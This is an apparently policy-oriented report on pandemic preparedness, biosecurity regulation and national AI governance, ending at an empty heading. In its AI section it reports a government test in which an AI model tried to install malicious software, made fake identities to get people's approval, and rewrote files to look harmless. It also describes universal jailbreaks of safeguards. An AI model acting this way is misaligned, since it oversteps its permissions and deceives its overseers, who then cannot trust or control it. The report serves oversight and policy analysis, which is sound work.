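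The government also used powers that no company has. The Defense Production Act let it require suppliers of scarce materials to fill vaccine orders first. Federal law protected manufacturers from most lawsuits over side effects. Regulators reviewed data as it arrived, and only they could authorise the vaccines.

The companies supplied the vaccines, most of the expertise in making them and much of the organisation of the trials, but some needed the government more than others. Moderna had never brought a product to market. Government scientists helped to design its vaccine, and public money paid for much of its development. Pfizer declined American money for research but accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable if the vaccine worked. BioNTech, its German partner, had designed the vaccine and received German public money. Pfizer would probably have produced a vaccine without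 Warp Speed, although perhaps not as many doses as quickly.

Britain's version was the Vaccine Taskforce, which Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had pressed for in the spring. Johnson appointed Kate Bingham, an investor in drug companies, to chair it and report directly to him. Her team of industry specialists and civil servants ordered more than 350 million doses of seven possible vaccines before anyone knew which would work. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, put the expected cost of buying, making and delivering vaccines at up to £11.7 billion. In December 2020 Britain became the first country to use the Pfizer vaccine outside trials.

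By the end of March 2021, nearly half of Britain's population had received a first dose, compared with roughly one person in eight in the European Union, which had signed its main contracts later. Britain also gave more people a first dose by delaying second doses, so its earlier contracts don't explain the whole lead. Most of western Europe had caught up by late summer.

Vallance also helped lead the scientific group whose early lockdown advice the Commons committees criticised. He therefore contributed to one of the worst decisions of the pandemic and one of the best within about two months. This matters for a funder hoping to improve government by finding the right people to support.

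### How many lives the vaccines saved

Estimates of how many lives Covid-19 vaccines saved differ enormously. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London modelled 185 countries and estimated that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths by December 2021 based on reported deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. In 2025, John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues estimated that vaccines had saved about 2.5 million lives worldwide by October 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, had earlier estimated that they saved more than 3 million in the United States alone.

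These researchers disagree about how many people would have died without vaccines. In the Imperial model, the virus spread through unvaccinated populations while restrictions stayed the same as in reality, and the estimate included people whom vaccines protected indirectly by slowing transmission. Governments and frightened citizens would probably have reacted to so many deaths, so the model may overstate the benefit. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that infection was less deadly and vaccines less protective. Even their estimate of 2.5 million lives saved is about a hundred times the number of deaths attributed to England's late lockdown.

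If companies would have developed Covid-19 vaccines anyway, a government programme saved only the lives that depended on having vaccines sooner or producing more doses. Nobody knows how many months Warp Speed gained. But Cutler and Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so the programme would have paid for itself if it reduced that cost by little more than a tenth of 1 per cent, and it's hard to see how it could have done less.

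Warp Speed did well on reach and speed but badly on durability. The Biden administration absorbed it into its own response in early 2021, and Britain dissolved the Vaccine Taskforce in 2022. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Moderna and Pfizer had used mRNA for their Covid-19 vaccines, and a previous health secretary had championed the technology five years earlier.

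### Why plans predicted so little

The evidence from countries and the evidence from inquiries conflict less than they seem to. Preparedness scores measure whether a government has a plan, a stockpile or a laboratory, but not whether its leader will act on advice in time. When infections double every few days, a decision made a week late can cancel out years of preparation.

The American case fits this explanation. Ledesma and colleagues ranked the United States first of all countries for preparedness, but only 41st of 57 high-income countries for age-adjusted excess deaths. They blame differences in policy between states, rules that delayed early testing, and mixed messages to the public. But the United States also created Warp Speed. A measure that averages results over two years and 50 states can make a government look mediocre when it made one very good decision and several bad ones.

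Bollyky and colleagues could not explain 61 per cent of the variation in infections. Good and bad decisions may account for some of that, but some is surely luck, such as which ski resorts and football matches the first carriers happened to visit. Inquiries focus on decisions, so they will tend to conclude that these mattered. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* questions whether predicting deaths in one pandemic is a fair test of preparedness scores. A laboratory network that made no difference to Covid could be vital against a disease that is easier to contain.

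Government effectiveness had one of the strongest associations with lower deaths in the study by Ledesma and colleagues, but no significant association with either outcome in the *Lancet* study. If the first result is right, general competence matters more than specific pandemic plans. That would be a problem for funders, because it's far easier to fund a plan than a competent government.

### A much deadlier pandemic

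Bollyky and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 killed about 3.4 of every 1,000 people it infected. To reach Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths, a disease that infected everyone on Earth would have to kill more than 60 per cent of them, about 180 times Covid's rate. No government has experience of a pandemic that deadly.

In a much deadlier pandemic, speed would matter even more, because each infection that a week's delay allowed would be far more likely to end in death. But people would need less persuading. If a disease killed most of those who caught it, few would wait for the government to tell them to stay at home, and there would be much less argument than in 2020 about whether restrictions were justified. The difficulty would be getting nurses, lorry drivers and power station engineers to go to work. To do that, a government would need a large stock of effective protective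 equipment before the outbreak. Britain's record on this is very poor, although stockpiling is one of the simplest things that a civil servant can arrange.

In a worse pandemic, vaccines might come too late. Eleven months from genetic sequence to first injections was very fast, but scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses, and Covid killed slowly enough for people to wait. How well a country fared might also depend much less on its population's age, which explains almost half the variation in Covid's fatality rate, and much more on whether it was an island that could close its borders and feed itself.

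Covid-19 offers almost no evidence about whether governments can prevent pandemics, since none stopped it from starting. Officials may make their most valuable decision against an engineered pathogen years before any outbreak, when they decide who can work with dangerous viruses and who can buy the DNA to build them.

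## National rules on dangerous biological research and DNA synthesis

To prevent a pandemic that starts with an engineered or escaped pathogen, a government has to restrict work that is usually legal and often useful, and it can't watch the disease spread and correct its mistakes as it can during an outbreak. Prevention could still matter more than anything a government does later, because such a pathogen could be worse than a natural one. Natural selection favours germs that spread, whether or not they kill, but somebody designing a weapon could aim for a germ that does both. Jaime Yassif, in a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), argues that governments should plan for synthesised pathogens as well as natural ones.

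A treaty bans biological weapons, but national governments hold most of the practical controls. They can license laboratories that keep dangerous germs, regulate companies that sell synthetic DNA, and refuse to fund an experiment.

### Five American policies in fourteen years

In 2011 two teams with American funding announced that they had altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This is gain-of-function research, in which scientists change a pathogen in ways that can make it more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new hosts. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains that scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. The American government issued a policy on risky biological research in 2012 and another, for universities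 and other institutions, in 2014.

In October 2014, after government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later exempted 10 of them. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a health department committee that reviewed proposals for research likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. The committee reviewed only a handful in the next five years, partly because the funding agency first had to decide that a proposal needed review.

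The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, which was due to start on 6 May 2025. Universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump blamed Biden for lax oversight and ordered officials to revise or replace the policy. His executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also told agencies to suspend funding for the most dangerous work in the meantime.

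The replacement was due within 120 days, by early September 2025. Later that month Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that the deadline had passed and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virology. The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It replaced the 2024 policy and the earlier ones of 2012, 2014 and 2017, so American researchers have had new rules about every three and a half years.

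### What the 2026 policy bans

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Research meets the definition if it could cause significant harm to society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or re-creating an extinct one.

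A scientist applying for a grant first certifies in writing whether the proposal might meet this definition. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps weigh the risks and benefits and plan changes that would keep the work outside the ban. A national review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. If an experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop it and report it within 24 hours.

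An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life sciences grants for up to five years. This would be ruinous for a large university, which gives it a strong reason to comply, but officials may hesitate to impose so severe a penalty. The funding agencies set up the review body and its members include government officials, though the government calls it independent.

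The ban doesn't cover privately funded research. Universities with federal grants must report any such work each year, but the government only "strongly encouraged" companies without federal money to adopt similar checks. The government concedes in a footnote that it can't stop all dangerous gain-of-function research without a new statute. The 2025 order had called for a strategy on research without federal funding, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's summary, *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*. Fourteen months later, the White House left the question to a working group.

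Scientists disagree about whether the ban will make pandemics less likely. When Trump signed the order, Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, said this research doesn't protect anyone from pandemics and could cause one by accident. The American Society for Microbiology said the categories banned by the 2026 policy are so broad that the country will be less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that he would rather invest in safer facilities and training.

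ASM represents people whose grants are at stake, but it has a point about the ban's breadth. Scientists often adapt a human virus to mice to test vaccines, which changes the range of hosts the virus can infect, one of the seven outcomes. The work is exempt from the ban only if reviewers agree that it couldn't seriously harm society. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised risky experiments, welcomes this use of judgement in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* because no list could cover everything scientists might try. Nobody has a good estimate of how many vaccines or treatments the research has made possible, or of how likely it is to cause an accident, so much will depend on who sits on the review body.

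The United States has older rules that cover private biology laboratories. Anyone who keeps listed pathogens, such as Ebola or anthrax, must register with the Federal Select Agent Program and submit to inspections. Congress strengthened the program in 2002, after the anthrax letters, and it has continued under four presidents. But it covers only listed pathogens, so it may miss a new one. NIH (2026) has proposed extending its safety rules, which now cover genetically altered material, to all biohazards. The extended rules would bind only the institutions that NIH funds.

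### How suppliers check orders for DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA online, and a company makes it from the sequence they send. In 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus this way. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private companies responded by developing software to check orders, years before the government attached any conditions to its grants.

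To screen an order, the supplier checks that the customer exists, works where they claim to and has a legitimate use for it. Software also compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a biologist at the supplier examines the order, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. The supplier may ask for an explanation before filling the order, or refuse it and alert the authorities. It also keeps records, which help investigators trace the material later. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from ASPR in the American health department, recommends similar checks for benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

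A company that screens voluntarily has to pay for those biologists, and its questions annoy some honest customers. Competitors that don't screen avoid both problems. A malicious buyer needs only one careless supplier, so if four-fifths of companies screen, the risk may fall by much less than four-fifths.

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has set goals for 2030 that take this into account. It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second figure refers to the suppliers that screen, a supplier picked at random would catch a dangerous order about 72 per cent of the time. Sentinel Bio also wants it to be hard to find out which suppliers might let an order through, and the 72 per cent would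 offer little protection against a buyer who knew which suppliers those were.

### The American screening rule

In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) made screening a condition of federal research funding through its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). OSTP issued the framework under Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The May 2025 order then required OSTP to revise or replace the framework, and OSTP took 18 months to do so.

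Part of the old timetable apparently stayed in effect. From 13 October 2026, suppliers were supposed to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. This is harder than looking for matches to a list, and *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that the promised guidance still hadn't appeared. The White House replaced the whole framework about three weeks after the standard was due to change.

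NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy issued on 5 November 2026 to replace Biden's framework. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, from certified suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers itself, whereas the government previously relied on their assurances. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, three and a half years after Biden's framework was issued.

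The Chinese science journalist 王 (2026) reports several American experts' reactions to the new US rule on synthetic DNA in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he isn't sure NIST will get the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the rule will lead suppliers to screen every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks screening is necessary but only one of many measures, and would put more money into vaccines and hospitals, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

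Esvelt's hope is reasonable for suppliers that sell to universities, since running two systems would be a nuisance. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A statute could require every supplier to screen every order, so that companies no longer lost business to competitors that don't screen. This may be partly why DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in signing an open letter for compulsory screening, which FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced in June. A statute could also let a regulator penalise suppliers directly instead of threatening their customers' grants.

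A president couldn't cancel a legal duty by executive order. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this argument in its *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), warning of "policy whiplash between administrations". ARI also asked Congress to let officials update the technical standards without a new law each time, because biology changes faster than legislation.

Both houses of Congress have bipartisan bills on screening, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine them and pass the combined bill early in the session that begins in January 2027, and wants the Commerce Department to issue binding rules a year later. Even on this schedule, suppliers would have no general duty to screen until about 2028. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support in both parties and in industry, but names congressional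 gridlock as an obstacle and warns that companies might capture their regulator. Hopkins also suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. That could spread screening faster than a treaty would, though only among companies that want to sell in the United States.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 aims to make the country resilient by 2030 to biological threats from nature, accidents and attacks. It covers understanding, preventing and responding to these threats, as well as detecting them early. The work continued after a change of government, and Labour ministers published guidance on synthetic DNA in October 2024, three months after taking office. The guidance recommends that suppliers check customers and sequences, and that laboratories buy from suppliers that do, but it creates no legal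 duty.

British law is stricter about biology laboratories. Private and public laboratories must both notify the Health and Safety Executive before working with genetically modified microbes, and they need its consent for the riskiest work. A 2001 anti-terrorism law also requires anyone holding certain pathogens to notify the Home Office.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law that would require DNA suppliers in the European Union to screen orders. The European Parliament and the member states can still change or reject it, so ARI (2026) is optimistic in calling it "must-pass". If they accept the screening rules, European suppliers would be legally required to screen orders, while American suppliers still are not.

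### The cancelled mRNA projects

Officials can also reduce a country's defences, as the American health department did in August 2025 when it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that these vaccines don't protect well against upper-airway infections such as Covid-19 and flu. He wanted to spend the money on vaccines that he said would be safer and keep working as viruses mutate. The department was already backing an older method that uses whole, inactivated viruses. Bhattacharya also argued that mRNA vaccines had lost the public's trust.

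Critics replied that the department was giving up its fastest way to make a vaccine against a new disease. Manufacturers can start designing an mRNA vaccine as soon as they have the virus's genetic sequence, and can use much the same equipment for different diseases. To make a whole-virus vaccine, they have to grow large amounts of the virus first.

Kennedy was right that protection against infection faded within months, but protection against severe illness and death lasted longer, and this would matter most in a deadly pandemic. Bhattacharya's worry about trust is also reasonable, since a vaccine that people refuse is useless, but a health department that publicly disparages a vaccine gives them another reason to refuse it. Better whole-virus vaccines may well be worth developing, but that doesn't require abandoning the faster method, and Operation Warp Speed had backed several types at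 once. Kennedy didn't need a vote in Congress to cancel the projects, which were worth nearly $500 million. That is a small sum compared with Warp Speed's budget, but companies that lose contracts may break up their teams, and an outbreak would leave little time to rebuild them.

### Whom the rules bind and who can undo them

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| American policy on high-risk research, 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The White House |
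| American DNA screening policy, 2026 | The same recipients, and suppliers that want to sell to them | The White House |
| American select agent rules | Anyone in the country holding listed pathogens | Congress, though officials can change the list |
| British DNA screening guidance, 2024 | Nobody | Ministers |
| European Commission's screening proposal, 2025 | Suppliers in the European Union, if it becomes law | The European Parliament and member states, by a new law |

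The American funding rules cover much of university science because so much of it depends on federal grants. They are better suited to preventing accidents than attacks, because they probably apply to a virologist who might let a dangerous flu strain escape but not to somebody planning to release one. The American government can refuse to fund an experiment abroad but can't forbid it.

A president can suspend funding in a day, but his officials took more than 14 months to write lasting rules on research and 18 months on DNA synthesis. These policies have also been replaced often. Most of the new ones were stricter than those they replaced, under presidents of both parties, with the 2017 decision to end the pause as an exception. The government lost years to rewriting, and universities prepared for rules that kept changing. No administration has abandoned oversight altogether, but only political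 habit prevents the next one from doing so.

Outsiders have had some influence on the details. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Nineteen months later, a footnote in the American research policy included the creation of such organisms in the funding ban. Wain-Hobson notes that this is in line with what many of those scientists wanted. Officials might have added the footnote without the article, but few of them were probably thinking about mirror organisms before it appeared. No established industry stood to lose from the ban.

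## What national governments have done about advanced AI

Rules on advanced AI affect some of the richest companies in the world. National governments have mostly tested AI systems with the companies' permission and asked the companies for voluntary commitments. Most of the binding rules come from American states, China and the European Union.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of an international summit on AI at Bletchley Park. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and by 2025 had more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S.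 Center for AI Safety* (2026), which implies that AISI receives about $80 million.

AISI has no legal power over AI companies and can't approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta let it test their systems under voluntary agreements, usually before release. AISI's researchers remove many of the restrictions in the public versions and set the systems hard tasks, such as finding flaws in software, to learn what a system could do in the wrong hands or with more freedom than its developers intended. They then tell the developer what they found.

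AISI has no legal powers, so it can reduce the risk only by persuading companies or ministers. It has unusually good access to ministers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. That autumn, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that the founding director had been promoted to oversee AI for the whole department, and that his interim replacement came from GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that intercepts communications.

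### What the tests found and what companies fixed

In April 2026 AISI showed that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, could exploit security weaknesses. The UK technology secretary said other governments wanted to learn from the institute's work (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

Eastern Eye reports that in a later test, Mythos tried to install malicious software and created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions, although nobody had specifically told it to do harm. It then rewrote files to look harmless. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. AISI said it had never seen autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

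An exercise like this shows that a model can deceive people, but not how often it would. If researchers run a test once and the model misbehaves, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate of misbehaviour is 2.5 to 100 per cent. If it misbehaves in 30 of 100 runs, the interval is 21 to 40 per cent. Even then, the rate applies to a model without its usual restrictions, so the public version might misbehave much less.

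A finding reduces the risk only if the developer acts on it. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, says that AISI's testers used to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, within minutes, but needed several hours with a later generation of models. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The longer search shows that companies improved their safeguards, but they might have done so without AISI, since they run their own tests and want to avoid scandals.

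The companies' statements are better evidence that government tests led to fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI said the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. It also said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, which led the company to restructure its safeguards.

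Companies benefit from appearing cooperative, so they have reason to publicise these cases, but the details are specific enough to be credible. All of the cases concern flaws that engineers could repair without giving up a product. A model's tendency to deceive people is much harder to remove, and fixing it might require a company to delay a release worth billions. AISI can recommend a delay but can't order one.

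### Who decides what Britain can test

In September 2026 Politico reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. AISI then said in a published letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

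On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he didn't name them all. He said that weeks of talks with the American government and the companies, some of them at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland, had secured the access. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain's best-known contribution to AI safety therefore depends on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as of the companies.

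A law could give AISI a firmer position. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, but more than two years later ministers had not introduced a bill. Narayan made a weaker promise in October: "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also said the government would look at how organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses, perhaps through a cyber security bill already in the House of Lords. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that this involved no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers. She added that any reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services that AI systems attack.

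Parliament could require AI companies to pass a safety test before they sell a model in Britain, as drug companies must with a medicine. A company might then leave Britain out of a launch, and ministers would have to explain to businesses why their foreign competitors had better software. This may be one reason no bill has appeared.

Ministers have more control over the government's own defences. Narayan said two pilot projects had used AI to help fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, and a central monitoring service had cut the average repair time from 50 days to eight. This work would help against cyberattacks by people or AI systems, but not against an engineered biological virus or a loss of control over AI that didn't involve British computers.

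### An American centre with three names

Joe Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, at about the same time as Sunak's institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute test their models. Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He wanted the center to help American industry and assess foreign systems, though it would continue to test for cyber and biological dangers. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

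The centre has continued testing models despite its changes of name. In May 2026 it was entering new voluntary agreements to evaluate them for dangers involving cyber attacks, infrastructure, biology and chemical weapons, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. But the organisation has grown weaker. It hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

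In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by Broadband Breakfast fear that political appointees could suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, because officials who work closer to the president are heard more easily but find it harder to publish bad news.

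Congress could make the centre more secure by establishing it in law. A bipartisan draft bill in June would have done this and given it $300 million over three years, ten times its present budget. Until such a bill passes, an administration can rename the centre, replace its director or stop its publications without a vote. AISI isn't established in law either, but it has kept its staff and budget under governments of two different parties.

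### The White House accord

In spring 2026 the Trump administration considered requiring companies to get clearance before releasing some advanced models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared this to how the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. By September the president was calling warnings about AI a "hoax", and Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

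On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and ensures that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
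3. Outside auditors check both.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the audits and makes the company act on them.

No layer includes a government official. The accord also has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". If a board committee ignored a bad audit, the public might never find out. The accord could still help honest executives. If a colleague wants to skip a check, they can now say that the company promised the president it would do it.

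On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. His vice-chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that nothing published when the group was launched gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

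Clayton has cited finance as an example to follow, because regulators and banks together worked out ways to measure risk. That precedent is not entirely reassuring, because before the 2008 financial crisis his old agency let investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, and the models badly underestimated the danger. He also told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests that he would be reluctant to slow American companies down.

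The administration's other requests in October were voluntary too. On 9 October the task force called on companies to disclose incidents immediately. A week later three agencies published ten sensible practices for preventing and handling incidents during training and testing, such as limiting what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) can connect to and preventing it from accessing monitoring systems.

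The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But the FTC's main job is to protect consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can punish a company that lies about its safeguards far more easily than one that openly describes a danger and goes ahead. Anthropic, for example, warns investors in the filing for its planned stock market listing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

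### Binding laws in the states

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only companies able to run many thousands of chips at once can reach. The strictest requirements apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

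New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois also had binding AI laws by May 2026, but the ones the National Law Review listed dealt with employment and biometric data, such as fingerprints, rather than catastrophes.

| Measure | Binding? | Whom it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for those earning over $500 million a year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
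| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Largely the same companies | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Utah's HB 286 | It would have been | Largely the same companies | Failed; its sponsor plans to bring it back |
| White House accord | No | Six companies | Signed on 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | It would be | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Awaiting a rewrite in the House |

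California's law is easy for companies to obey. It requires them to write and follow a safety plan, but they choose most of what goes into it, and the state can't block a model's release if the plan is poor. The law's computing threshold will also become a less reliable measure of danger as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. But legislators can add to the existing law, and its duty to report incidents gives officials information that companies would otherwise share only voluntarily.

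Some state officials have tried to go further through the courts. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In October eight other attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety.

### The attempts to override them

Technology companies and the White House want one national AI standard, and say that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, and in July the FTC proposed a policy statement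 that would treat some of them as already overridden. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC argues that only Congress can displace state law.

The White House has influenced state legislators. In February it wrote to a Republican leader in the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

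Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. Opposing the White House on AI didn't stop him from winning, though Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) doesn't show that the issue decided the vote. He says he will reintroduce the bill (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

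The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and would stop states from adding their own requirements in those areas. In November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not yet agreed to it.

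Trahan's position improved because her party won both houses of Congress in November. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even a united Democratic party would need votes from up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

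Some Republicans might support laws to prevent AI catastrophes. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue, and one of the three heads of a new House caucus on AI safety is a Republican. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Many of them were probably thinking about electricity bills, jobs or their children's chatbots, so the poll is weaker evidence of support for such laws than it appears.

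### China's registration and labelling rules

China has had binding national rules for longer than the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video with a hidden marker in the file and, where people might be misled, a visible notice.

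China's rules show that a government can make companies seek approval before a launch without destroying its AI industry. But the assessments largely concern content, including political views the Communist Party dislikes, and they apply to services for the public, not to models a company uses internally. A model that never mentions a banned topic could still help somebody attack a power grid. China already has the inspectors and legal powers to test for such dangers, so it could move faster than the US government if its leaders decided to.

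### The Medicare breach

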